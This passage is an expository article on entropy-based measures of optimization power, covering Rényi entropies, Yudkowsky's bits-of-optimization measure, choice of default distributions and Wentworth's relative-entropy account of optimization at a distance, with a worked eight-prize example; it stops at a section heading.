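# Entropy-based measures of goal-directedness and optimization power

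## Entropy, and what makes a group of measures a family

Optimization power is the extent to which a person, machine or process brings about outcomes that are high in some ranking and would otherwise have been unlikely. Goal-directedness, a related concept, is the extent to which behaviour looks like the pursuit of a goal. Several researchers have proposed measures of one or the other, most of them in bits, the unit of information in information theory. Some measures count how few outcomes are at least as good as the one that occurred. Others compare two probability distributions, or quantify how well a goal predicts a system's actions, how briefly its behaviour can be described, or how much information its actions share with its surroundings.

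Claude Shannon gave the vague word "information" an exact meaning in 1948, and that precedent is part of the attraction of measuring optimization. *Optimisation Measures* (mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) asks whether utility functions or preference orderings could yield a measure of optimization in the same way. Shannon's entropy now belongs to a large family of measures connected by theorems. Sharing a unit is a much weaker connection. Energy and torque can both be expressed in newton-metres, but torque is not a kind of energy. So before asking whether the measures of optimization form a family, we need to know what makes the entropies one.

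### Preferences, policies and eight prizes

A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better but doesn't specify the sizes of the gaps between them. A utility function gives each outcome a number, which requires more information than a ranking provides. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that choices between lotteries can supply this information. For example, a person might prefer gold to silver and silver to bronze. If bronze has utility 0 and gold has utility 1, the utility of silver is the chance of gold at which the person is indifferent between getting silver for certain and a gamble between gold and bronze. If a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy a short list of axioms, there is a utility function for which the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This is expected utility theory, the orthodox normative account of choice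 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*.

The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, doesn't change which choices the function predicts. The ratio of one utility difference to another also stays the same, but ratios of the utilities themselves can change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that those ratios would be meaningful only if there were a non-arbitrary reason to assign some option a utility of zero.

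A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy and the environment together determine the probability of each outcome. The default distribution (sometimes called the baseline or reference distribution) gives the probability each outcome would have if the system did nothing or acted at random.

One example illustrates all the measures. There are eight prizes, worth 0 through 7. By default each has probability 1/8, so the average worth is 3.5. A first chooser draws twice, putting the first prize back before the second draw, and keeps the better of the two. Of the 64 equally likely pairs of draws, (x + 1)² have both prizes worth at most x, and x² have both worth less than x. The better prize is therefore worth exactly x in (x + 1)² − x² = 2x + 1 pairs. This gives prize x probability (2x + 1)/64 and raises the average to 308/64, or about 4.81. A second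 chooser sees all eight prizes and always takes the best.

| Worth of prize | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 8/64 | 8/64 | 8/64 | 8/64 | 8/64 | 8/64 | 8/64 | 8/64 |
| Better of two draws | 1/64 | 3/64 | 5/64 | 7/64 | 9/64 | 11/64 | 13/64 | 15/64 |
| Always the best | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The prizes also show that much of a utility scale is arbitrary. Multiplying every worth by ten and adding a hundred turns 7, 5 and 4 into 170, 150 and 140. The gap between the first two is still twice the gap between the last two, but the ratio of best to worst among the three drops from 1.75 to about 1.21. A measure whose value changes under this rescaling depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Squaring the original worths gives 49, 25 and 16, which keeps the order but changes the gaps to 24 and 9, so the first gap is no longer twice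 the second. Someone who has only a preference ordering cannot tell the squared worths from the original ones.

In this example, inaction and random action give the same default distribution, which is unusual. Each prize has probability 1/8 whether the first chooser always keeps the first draw or tosses a coin to decide which of the two prizes to keep. When the two distributions differ, an analyst has to pick one as the default.

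### Surprisal, entropy and their relatives

The surprisal of an event with probability p is log(1/p). Logarithms to base 2 give bits and natural logarithms give nats, with 1 nat equal to about 1.44 bits. An event with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. The surprisals of independent events add because their probabilities multiply.

Entropy is the average surprisal of a distribution's outcomes, H(P) = Σ p(x) log(1/p(x)). If a source prints the letter a half the time and the letters b and c a quarter of the time each, the surprisals are 1, 2 and 2 bits, and the entropy is 1.5 bits. Entropy also limits how compactly the letters can be encoded. If a is written as 0, b as 10 and c as 11, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can split a run of digits into letters without commas. This code averages 1.5 digits per letter, and no code with this property has a shorter average.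 In general, the shortest achievable average length lies between the entropy and the entropy plus one bit. This result is Shannon's noiseless coding theorem, which Grünwald and Vitányi explain in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2004).

Now suppose the printer's engineers had prepared for a different source, one in which a and b each have probability 1/4 and c has probability 1/2. Their code gives two digits to a, two to b and one to c. Applied to the first source, it takes 1.75 digits per letter on average. This is the cross-entropy of the two distributions: the average code length when outcomes from one are coded for the other. The excess over the entropy, here 0.25 bits, is the relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

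D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)).

Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is not symmetric. If a coin always lands heads but the code is designed for a fair coin, the relative entropy is the 1 bit wasted per toss. If the coin is fair but the code allows only for heads, tails has no codeword and the relative entropy is infinite.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable saves, on average, in describing another. A listener who learns only whether the first source printed an a goes from 1.5 bits of uncertainty about the letter to an average of 0.5, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Mutual information is also a relative entropy whose first argument is the true joint distribution of the two variables and whose second is the distribution they would have if they were independent, so it is symmetric and never negative.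 A single observation, however, can convey a negative amount of information. Grünwald and Vitányi give a case in which a rare signal turns near-certainty about a variable into an even chance.

The most important property of relative entropy for what follows is the data-processing inequality, which states that passing two distributions through the same noisy step cannot increase the relative entropy between them. Suppose a smudge makes b and c look alike. The first source now shows a legible a half the time and the second a quarter of the time, and the relative entropy falls from 0.25 bits to about 0.21. If the smudge instead makes a and c look alike, both sources show the blurred mark three quarters of the time, and the relative entropy falls to zero. Similarly, processing one variable cannot increase its mutual information with another.

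Alfréd Rényi's *On Measures of Entropy and Information* (1961) uses an early case of the inequality to study Markov chains. A Markov chain here is a system that moves at random between finitely many states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Rényi assumed that every move has positive probability. He proved that the relative entropy between the chain's current distribution and its stationary distribution never rises from one step to the next and tends to zero. The chain's distribution therefore approaches the stationary one regardless of where the chain started.

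### How the entropies came to form a family

Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* sets three requirements for a measure of uncertainty. It should vary continuously with the probabilities. When outcomes are equally likely, it should increase with their number. And if a choice is split into two successive choices, the total uncertainty should equal that of the first plus that of the second multiplied by the probability that the second choice occurs. For the three-letter source, the choice between a and "not a" has 1 bit of uncertainty, and half the time it is followed by a choice between b and c, which has another bit, so the total is 1.5 bits. Shannon proved that only the entropy defined above meets all three requirements, up to a constant that sets the unit.

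Shannon wrote that his uniqueness theorem for entropy was "in no way necessary for the present theory" and that the real justification of his definitions would lie in their implications. He could say this because his coding theorems provided that justification.

The grouping rule, the requirement about successive choices, does most of the work in singling out his formula. Rényi asked what happens when one puts something weaker in its place, namely that the entropies of independent experiments add. Many more formulas then qualify, among them the one-parameter family

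H_α(P) = log(Σ p(x)^α) / (1 − α),

the entropies of order α. Shannon's entropy is the limit as α approaches 1. Each of the others fails the grouping rule but keeps additivity.

Rényi's reason for this particular family is worth following. Shannon's entropy is the arithmetic mean of the surprisals. There are other means: apply some increasing function g to each number, average the results, and undo g at the end. Additivity restricts the choice. If one combines an experiment with an independent event of surprisal y, every surprisal goes up by y, and so the mean must go up by exactly y as well. Rényi showed, in a setting that covers relative entropy too, that only two kinds of function g have this property, linear functions and exponential ones. The linear functions lead back to Shannon. The exponential functions lead to the entropies of order α, and the relative version leads to the divergences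 of order α,

D_α(P‖Q) = log(Σ p(x)^α q(x)^(1−α)) / (α − 1),

with ordinary relative entropy as the limit at α = 1.

The family includes older measures. As α goes to 0, the formula gives the Hartley entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes, whatever their probabilities. As α goes to infinity, it gives the min-entropy, the surprisal of the most likely outcome, which cryptographers use because a guesser will try that outcome first. The higher the order, the more weight the formula gives to common outcomes relative to rare ones. For the three-letter source, the Hartley entropy is 1.58 bits, the Shannon entropy is 1.5, the entropy of order 2 is about 1.42, and the min-entropy is 1.

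Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, collect the proofs that D_α never decreases as α grows and that H_α is the logarithm of the number of outcomes minus the divergence of order α from the uniform distribution. Together, these results imply that entropy never increases with order, so the pattern in the example holds generally. They also prove the data-processing inequality for every order from zero to infinity, and show that if P is Q conditioned on an event, D_α(P‖Q) equals the surprisal of that event at every order. For example, the distribution for a card known to be a heart diverges from the distribution for an unknown card from the same shuffled pack by 2 bits at every order.

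Rényi had noticed that mixtures of his entropies are also additive. Mathematicians have since shown that any measure that is both additive and monotone must be such a mixture. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, proved that every divergence that adds over independent experiments and obeys the data-processing inequality is an integral, or weighted combination, of Rényi divergences. Rubboli, Haapasalo and Tomamichel (2026) give the corresponding result for entropies in *A complete characterisation of conditional entropies*. If an entropy is unchanged by relabelling the outcomes, is never lowered by mixing, adds over independent variables, and equals one bit for a fair coin, then it is a weighted average of Rényi entropies. For example, the midpoint between the Hartley entropy and the min-entropy, which is 1.29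 bits for the three-letter source, meets all four conditions, though it has little use.

If P has a lower Rényi entropy than Q at every order, then for large enough n, some mixing operation turns n independent copies of P into n independent copies of Q. Mixing never lowers an admissible entropy, and the entropies of independent copies add, so n times the entropy of P is at most n times the entropy of Q. Dividing by n shows that the entropy of P is at most that of Q. A few more steps show that an admissible entropy can depend only on a distribution's Rényi entropies, and a standard theorem about linear functionals then gives the weights.

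Balsubramani (2026), in *All you need is log*, explains why logarithms appear throughout this subject. If a comparison of two distributions adds over independent repetitions, repeating an experiment n times multiplies the comparison by n. The repetition also raises the overlap between the distributions (the sum inside the formula for D_α, for orders between 0 and 1) to the power n. Among functions that respect data processing, only the logarithm converts the nth power into multiplication by n. Without additivity, a much wider class, the f-divergences, becomes admissible. Additivity is therefore a substantive assumption that has to be justified in each new field.

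### From distributions to single strings

Kolmogorov complexity is defined for individual objects, whereas all these quantities are defined for probability distributions. The complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. No program can compute K(x) for every x.

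Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity are both measured in bits, and Grünwald and Vitányi prove that they are close on average. For any computable distribution f, the expected Kolmogorov complexity of an outcome is at least the entropy of f, and it exceeds the entropy by at most K(f) plus a constant, where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. For example, a source that emits one of two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however complex the messages are, but K(f) is large when the messages are complex because a program for the distribution has to contain them. Grünwald and Vitányi also report that every linear inequality that holds between Shannon entropies holds between the corresponding Kolmogorov complexities, and vice versa, up to an error that grows only logarithmically.

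For long sequences, the gap between complexity and entropy becomes negligible relative to their size. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (Baez, 2023) states that when strings are drawn one after another from the same distribution, the complexity of the whole run divided by its total entropy tends to 1 with probability 1. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) state that, for a computable distribution, the complexity per symbol tends to the Shannon entropy for every sequence that is random, in a precise sense, with respect to that distribution, rather than only with probability 1. Baez also treats complexity as a form of surprisal. When a universal computer runs a program generated by coin tosses, the surprisal of its printing x is K(x), up to a bounded error.

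### Four tests

The entropies, then, have more in common than a unit, and one can ask the same of any other group of measures.

1. Some list of reasonable requirements admits only one measure, or a small class that one can describe completely.
2. The measures are special cases of one formula.
3. Inequalities between them hold for every input.
4. Where two of them apply to the same object they agree, exactly or within an error that has a known bound.

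These tests are not equally hard to pass. The test of a common formula is the easiest to pass trivially, because an author can always join two unrelated measures with a parameter that switches between them. Rényi's parameter does more than that, since at every order, including those without names, the entropy is additive and never falls when the probabilities are made more even. A uniqueness theorem is only as good as the case for its axioms, and Shannon's remark is a reason not to rely on one alone. An inequality is most useful when one also knows where it becomes an equality, as the inequalities between Rényi entropies of different orders do on any uniform distribution.

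Agreement depends on how large the error is relative to the entropy. A constant that is negligible for a sequence of a million letters is significant for a single choice among eight prizes, where the default distribution has an entropy of only 3 bits and the overhead of a programming language can easily exceed that.

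## Yudkowsky's measure: how small a target was hit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed measuring optimization in bits. His essay *Optimization* (2008) begins with the example of a Toyota Corolla. The car contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange them would give a working vehicle. Even fewer would give one at least as good as a Corolla. The car's designers therefore hit a tiny target in an enormous space. Yudkowsky measures an optimization process by the size of the target it hits relative to the space of possibilities.

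A month later Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) set out the definition at length. It needs a preference ordering and some way to size up sets of outcomes, which in a finite case can be plain counting. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, divide by the number of all outcomes, and take minus the logarithm:

OP(x) = −log₂(number of outcomes at least as good as x / number of all outcomes).

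Someone who gets the prize worth 6 has the second best of eight. Two prizes are at least that good, so the fraction is 2/8 and the score is 2 bits. The best prize scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0. Each further bit halves the target, so 20 bits corresponds to a target of about one in a million. Only the order of the prizes matters, so squaring or rescaling their values doesn't change any score.

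### From counting to weighting

Because the measure counts outcomes, the score depends on how they are listed. Suppose the prize worth 7 comes in eight colours and nobody cares about colour. Listing each colour separately gives fifteen outcomes, eight of which tie for best, so taking the best prize scores only log₂(15/8), or about 0.91 bits. Counting doesn't work at all if the outcomes vary continuously.

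Yudkowsky's own explanation of the score suggests a remedy. The score should express how improbable the result would be in the absence of optimization, so the natural weights are the probabilities in the default distribution. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), use those weights even where counting is possible:

OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(x′),

where the sum runs over every x′ at least as good as x. The score is now the surprisal, under the default, of doing at least as well as x. (It is also the relative entropy from the default to the default conditioned on doing that well.) The eight colours share the original probability of 1/8, so the best prize scores 3 bits again. For the original eight prizes the default is uniform and the two versions agree.

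| Worth of prize | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes at least as good | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Score in bits | 0 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 1 | 1.42 | 2 | 3 |

Most processes have several possible outcomes, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel score an action by averaging the scores of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. For the chooser who keeps the better of two draws, multiplying each score in the table by its probability, (2x + 1)/64, and adding the results gives about 1.61 bits. The chooser who always takes the best prize scores 3 bits.

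For uncertain outcomes, Yudkowsky instead considered the fraction of all possible plans whose expected utility, under a given utility function, is at least as high as that of the plan in question. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy later built a measure on a similar comparison of policies. Comparing plans can give a very different score from comparing outcomes, even for the same behaviour. A policy for the first chooser specifies which prize to keep for each ordered pair of draws. The two prizes differ in 56 of the 64 pairs, so 56 yes-or-no choices matter, and only one combination of them always keeps the better prize. If all policies count equally, the target is one in 2⁵⁶ and the score is 56 bits, compared with 1.61 bits for the outcomes. If the policy may not depend on the order of the draws, only 28 choices matter and the score is 28 bits.

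Scoring plans also requires someone to supply the expected utilities. A mind with better information than the scorer may pick plans whose merit the scorer can't see, and the scorer will then underestimate that mind. Yudkowsky notes that the main sign of this would be that the mind keeps getting better results, on average, than the scorer expected.

### What doing nothing scores

A single random draw from the default averages about 1.09 bits, the mean of the eight scores in the table, so the first chooser's 1.61 bits is only 0.52 bits better than chance. The worst outcome scores 0 and every other outcome scores more, so even a chooser who deliberately keeps the worse of two draws averages 0.57 bits.

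The size of this offset depends on how finely the ordering divides the outcomes. With many equally likely outcomes and no ties, it approaches its maximum of 1 nat, or 1.44 bits. In that case, someone who keeps the best of n random draws averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n nats, where the first term is the offset. Once n is large, each additional bit of optimization corresponds to roughly doubling the number of random draws.

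Subtracting the default's average score would give the default an average score of zero. But that average varies from problem to problem, so a raw score is hard to interpret without knowing it.

The score also doesn't measure the evidence for an optimizer, although Yudkowsky wrote that it "plugs directly into Bayesian updating". A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* compared this claim to a common mistake about p-values, which give the probability that chance would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Evidence depends on how probable the actual outcome is under each hypothesis, not on the probability of better outcomes. If any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though an outcome at least that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

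In the prize example, the score also differs from the evidence that someone was choosing. The prize worth 3 scores 0.68 bits, but its probability is 7/64 if someone keeps the better of two draws and 8/64 if there is a single draw, so seeing it should slightly lower one's confidence that anyone was choosing. The prize worth 7 scores 3 bits, but it is only 15/8 times as likely with the better-of-two chooser as by chance, which is 0.91 bits of evidence.

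Because the score is a surprisal, the scores of independent tasks add if success means doing at least as well on every task. Someone who gets the prize worth 6 from each of two separate boxes then hits a target of 4 pairs out of 64, for 2 + 2 = 4 bits. But a preference ordering has to rank all the pairs, including those that are better in one box and worse in the other. If the person ranks pairs by total worth, the target grows to the six pairs worth 12 or more, and the score drops to about 3.42 bits.

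### States that climb an ordering

Alex Altair, who founded the research group Dovetail, applies the measure even to systems that make no choices, such as a ball rolling into a valley. For Altair, optimization occurs whenever a system's state moves up some ordering over time. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* uses just two orderings, one of states and one of moments in time. With these, one can tell whether a trajectory is rising, but usually not whether it is rising more strongly than another. That comparison needs more structure, such as a probability distribution over the states, which lets Altair use Yudkowsky's measure.

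Altair scores the movement by subtracting the earlier state's score from the later state's, which cancels the offset. Going from the prize worth 4 to the prize worth 6 counts as 1 bit, going back counts as −1 bit, and staying put counts as 0. If the first chooser starts with the first draw and ends with the better of the two, the average movement is 1.61 − 1.09 = 0.52 bits.

Dovetail's *Optimization* distinguishes an optimizing system (anything whose state moves up an ordering) from an optimizer (the region of the system responsible for that movement). A system can be optimizing without containing an optimizer. Dovetail also uses "optimization power" for a rate, in bits per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics, whereas Yudkowsky uses it for a total.

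In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair also separates optimization from agency. Agents have to choose between actions with uncertain results, which takes more than an ordering of outcomes. Altair's example has five states, A to E, in rising order. One gamble gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and the other gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. If the states have utilities 1 to 5, both gambles have an expected utility of 3.4, so the choice between them depends on how uneven the gaps between the utilities are. Altair argues that natural selection and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network step by step to reduce its error, never have to make such a choice, so both are optimization without agency.

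Averaging Yudkowsky's scores ranks the second gamble above the first. If the five states are equally likely by default, A scores 0 bits, B 0.32, D 1.32 and E 2.32, so the first gamble averages 1.02 bits and the second 1.39. This averaging treats bits as utilities, but the bits come from the default distribution and don't reflect anyone's attitude to risk. Altair avoids the problem by working with deterministic systems, which follow a single trajectory. The averaged score also fails several requirements that MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel later set for a utility-based measure.

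One respondent to Altair argued that weights can make sense without an agent. If a ball gets stuck in a large hole ten times as often as in a small one, perhaps the large hole deserves a higher utility. The respondent conceded that it is somewhat circular to infer a utility function from a system's behaviour and then score the system against it. Orderings can be misused in the same way. After 30 coin tosses, anyone can claim that some mind wanted that exact sequence and credit it with 30 bits. To prevent this, Yudkowsky requires that attributing a preference shorten the total description of what happens, including the description of the preference. A preference for 30 particular tosses takes as long to state as the tosses themselves, so attributing it does not shorten the description.

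### Choosing the default

The prizes came with a default distribution. In other cases someone has to construct one, and Altair's *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) shows how unclear the phrase "in the absence of" an optimizer is. It could mean that the matter composing the optimizer is missing, that the matter is present but inactive, or that the optimizer never existed. These alternatives are hard even to picture for evolution or a forest fire.

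A commenter on Altair's post suggested getting a baseline by replacing the optimizer's output with random noise. For an AI that affects the world only through a network connection, this means giving every possible signal the same probability and seeing which outcomes follow. The method separates skill from physical power, because a paralysed person's random baseline cannot raise an arm either. Altair objected that forest fires, natural selection and car factories have no clear output channels, and that random output can be far from neutral. A car under random control lurches about and hits things, whereas a car with no capabilities just sits there. The commenter replied that lurching about is what to expect from a car directed by zero intelligence. Both are reasonable baselines for a car without a driver, but the same safe journey would score very differently against each.

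Changing the default can even change a score by an infinite amount. Suppose a person who does nothing gets no prize, which is no better than getting the prize worth 0. If inaction is the default, the probability of getting a prize worth 1 or more is zero, so the prize worth 1 has an infinite score. The same prize scores 0.19 bits if the default is random choice.

Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) explains why the default seems unproblematic in only some cases. A selection process, such as an algorithm that tries out many candidate designs, has an explicit space of candidates, so an observer can compare its output with a randomly chosen candidate. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, takes only one path through the world, so the observer has to decide what the counterfactual alternatives are. Drawing prizes from a known set of eight is much closer to selection.

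Abram Demski has since raised a more fundamental difficulty, using an example of Yudkowsky's. A visitor to a city gets a lift to the airport from a local friend. The visitor can't predict any single turn but can predict that they will arrive. The obvious default is a friend who turns at random, but sampling from the visitor's beliefs wouldn't produce it, because the visitor expects to reach the airport. To get that default, the visitor has to forget that the friend is a competent agent while keeping every other belief. A general procedure for doing this would probably have to detect the agent first. Demski concludes that the measure is better suited to checking a suspected agent than to finding one.

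In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected that if optimization means hitting an improbable target, then learning how a machine works should make it less of an optimizer, and programmers who know where their own algorithm will end up should see no optimization in it. Altair replied that the probabilities are deliberately calculated as if the optimizer were absent. Knowing that an optimizer is present makes the result unsurprising, but it does not change how probable the result would be without one.

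Another reply used a robot that tidies a room. If an observer gives the room a 1/2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, a robot that tidies it scores 11 bits, however well the observer understands the robot. This answers Baker's objection as stated, but the score still depends on someone's beliefs about a world that didn't happen. An observer who thought the chance was one in a million would give the robot about 20 bits for the same work. The person who gave the robot example suggested setting up the same messy room with and without the robot and comparing the results. If a system can be run many times, the observed frequency can replace the observer's belief. But establishing a frequency of 1/2,048 would take thousands of trials, and nobody can rerun the history of life without natural selection.

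### Rarity and effort

A commenter in the same discussion wanted a measure that also reflects how hard a goal is to achieve. The commenter's example was two buttons that are equally easy to press, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly higher on Yudkowsky's measure. Difficulty also depends on the place, since tacos are easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert. A default distribution that varies with the place could capture this, but estimating how much less likely tacos are in the desert already requires an account of what makes them hard to get. For this reason the commenter called finding the default distribution "the entire problem".

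Yudkowsky intended to measure how rare good outcomes are, not how hard they are to reach. In the comments on his *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), a reader named Toby tested this with two tasks. The first is to output ten million bits that are all the same. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The second is to output ten million bits that make a pleasant song when played as an audio file. Many more strings qualify, so success scores less, even though this task is harder than the first, which takes only a few lines of code. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy because a person immediately sees a short program for it. It would be the harder task for someone who tried random strings and learned only whether each was right or wrong. That is true, but it means that the score tracks difficulty only for a searcher that learns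 nothing from its failures, and most useful optimizers do learn from theirs.

In a comment on Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a reader objected that exhaustive search, which tries every option, would receive the maximum score. Armstrong answered that the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and the time available. A machine that will be smashed in a year, before it can finish its search, scores zero. On this reading the score is well defined, but it doesn't carry over to the same algorithm on a faster computer.

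Yudkowsky first proposed to account for effort by dividing optimization power by the resources used, and he called the result intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson objected, and Yudkowsky conceded that the division was naive. If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratios are equal, but the second mind may be much better designed. A blind search would need about a trillion times as many tries, on average, to reach 80 bits as to reach 40. Yudkowsky allowed that it might be necessary to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources.

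### Bringing in the sizes of utilities

Rare outcomes needn't be much better than common ones. Armstrong pointed out that an AI is not frightening if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A commenter replied that this is a fact about the problem. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, one bit is enough to find one, and another hundred bits will achieve little. Altair's 2012 post describes two optimizers that reach the same utility and have the same fraction of outcomes above them. They get the same score, even though one missed far better outcomes than the other.

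MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to take these sizes into account by replacing shares of default probability with shares of default expected utility. Because utilities have no natural zero, they measured each one from the utility of the worst outcome, u_w:

OP_u(x) = −log₂[Σ p(x′)(u(x′) − u_w) / Σ p(x′)(u(x′) − u_w)].

The numerator sums over the outcomes at least as good as x, and the denominator sums over all outcomes. The score does not depend on the arbitrary choice of utility scale. The eight prizes are worth 28 in total, so the best prize now scores log₂(28/7) = 2 bits, and the second best scores log₂(28/13), or about 1.11 bits.

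Adding a ninth outcome that is worth −100 and has probability zero whatever anyone does changes nobody's behaviour or prospects. But all the utilities are now measured from −100, so the best prize's score rises to log₂(828/107), or about 2.95 bits. As the impossible outcome gets worse, the differences between the real prizes become negligible compared with their distance from the bottom. The score then approaches the 3 bits of Yudkowsky's measure, and the information about utilities that MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted to include disappears. They recognized the problem but wrote that the extra outcome can make the score arbitrarily low, when their formula makes it rise.

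The effect is larger for the tidying robot. With only two outcomes, the tidy room accounts for all the default expected utility above the worst outcome, so the robot scores 0 bits instead of 11. Adding an impossible outcome in which the room burns down, with a utility as far below the untidy room's as the untidy room's is below the tidy room's, raises the robot's score to 10 bits.

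## Relative entropy from a reference distribution, and its loss over distance

Optimization can also be measured without reference to preferences. In *Optimization at a Distance* and a sequel, the alignment researcher John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2022), measures how far a system shifts the probabilities of states. In his example, a marble is equally likely to be in any of a box's 16 slots. Someone turns the box on its side and shakes it, which leaves the marble equally likely to be in any of the 4 slots on the lower side. The number of possible slots has halved twice, so the person has performed 2 bits of optimization.

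In general, Wentworth's bits of optimization are the relative entropy D(P‖R) of the actual distribution P from a reference distribution R, his term for the default. Each of the marble's 4 lower slots contributes 1/4 × log₂((1/4)/(1/16)), or half a bit, for a total of 2 bits. Yudkowsky's measure also gives 2 bits if those slots rank equally and above the rest. For the eight prizes, both measures give 3 bits to a chooser who always takes the best. A chooser who keeps the better of two draws averages 1.61 bits on Yudkowsky's measure but gets only about 0.27 on Wentworth's. A single random draw gets 0 bits on Wentworth's measure, so there is no offset to subtract.

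Unlike Yudkowsky's score, relative entropy also measures evidence. Cover's *Which Processes Satisfy the Second Law?* describes relative entropy as an expected log likelihood ratio. A single prize from the better-of-two chooser gives between −3 and 0.91 bits of evidence that someone was choosing, and the average over the prizes this chooser gets is 0.27 bits.

The order of the two distributions matters. With the reference first, the better-of-two chooser would score 0.38 bits, and the always-the-best chooser would score infinity because the default produces seven prizes that this chooser never takes. AI developers commonly use Wentworth's order, with the reference second, when they penalize a language model for drifting from an earlier version during training. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the penalty is large where the new model often produces something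 the reference model rarely would.

Wentworth introduces his measure as a compression of possibilities, but the score equals the fall in entropy only if the reference is uniform. Suppose a marble lands in the left of two slots 90% of the time, and someone makes the odds even. The entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1, yet the person scores 0.74 bits. Similarly, moving a bell curve by ten standard deviations without narrowing it scores about 72 bits. One of Wentworth's readers doubted that moving a bell curve far without narrowing it was optimization. But heating a cold house is surely steering, even though it may shift the house's temperatures without narrowing their range.

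### Why the bits can only fall

Wentworth wanted to know how much an agent can affect things far away from it. Anyone can describe a rock as optimizing its own behaviour by treating whatever it does as its goal. The more interesting agents optimize things at a distance, through many intermediate steps. For example, someone planning a party acts today, and their actions influence the party through the state of the world at each moment until then.

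Call the optimizer's direct outputs M₀ and the successive layers of the world between the optimizer and its target M₁, M₂ and so on. The theorem compares two versions of this chain, one with the actual optimizer and one with the reference. It assumes that only the optimizer differs, so each layer responds to the layer before it in the same way in both versions:

P(Mᵢ₊₁ | Mᵢ) = R(Mᵢ₊₁ | Mᵢ).

The proof uses the chain rule for relative entropy. The probability of a pair (x, y) is the probability of x times the probability of y given x. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the relative entropy of the pair also splits in two:

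D(X, Y) = D(X) + D(Y | X).

Here D(X) is the relative entropy between the actual and reference distributions of X. The last term is the relative entropy between the actual and reference distributions of Y given x, averaged over the actual distribution of X.

Now apply the rule to two neighbouring layers, taking the earlier one first. The later layer responds identically in both versions, so D(Mᵢ₊₁ | Mᵢ) is zero, and

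D(Mᵢ, Mᵢ₊₁) = D(Mᵢ).

Taking the later layer first gives

D(Mᵢ, Mᵢ₊₁) = D(Mᵢ₊₁) + D(Mᵢ | Mᵢ₊₁).

Both right-hand sides equal the same quantity, so

D(Mᵢ) = D(Mᵢ₊₁) + D(Mᵢ | Mᵢ₊₁).

The last term is an average of relative entropies, so it cannot be negative. Therefore D(Mᵢ₊₁) ≤ D(Mᵢ), and the bits at any layer are at most the bits in the optimizer's direct outputs.

Relative entropy can fall steeply with distance. Suppose a courier delivers the chosen prize but has an even chance of swapping it for a random one of the eight. For a chooser who always picks the best prize, the 3 bits fall to 0.78, and a second such courier reduces them to 0.23. The average worth falls more slowly, from 7 to 5.25 and then to about 4.38. If a keyboard is unplugged, the loss is immediate and total, because none of the bits a typist produces at the keys reach the screen.

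This is the data-processing inequality applied along a chain, and one of Wentworth's readers recognized it as a version of the second law of thermodynamics. Cover's earlier proof for Markov chains uses the same two expansions. Cover also shows that entropy itself rises from every starting distribution only if the chain's stationary distribution is uniform.

The second law also restricts where optimization can happen. Daniel C, in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, points out that the microscopic laws of physics are reversible, so an agent cannot map many states of the whole universe to a few. It can do this only to a part of the universe, for example by releasing heat into the surroundings or by storing a record of the part's earlier state in its own memory. A reversible step also preserves relative entropy, because the later state determines the earlier one, which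 makes the last term in the proof zero. Under reversible laws, the bits that disappear from the target remain in the state of the whole universe.

### What counts as a chain

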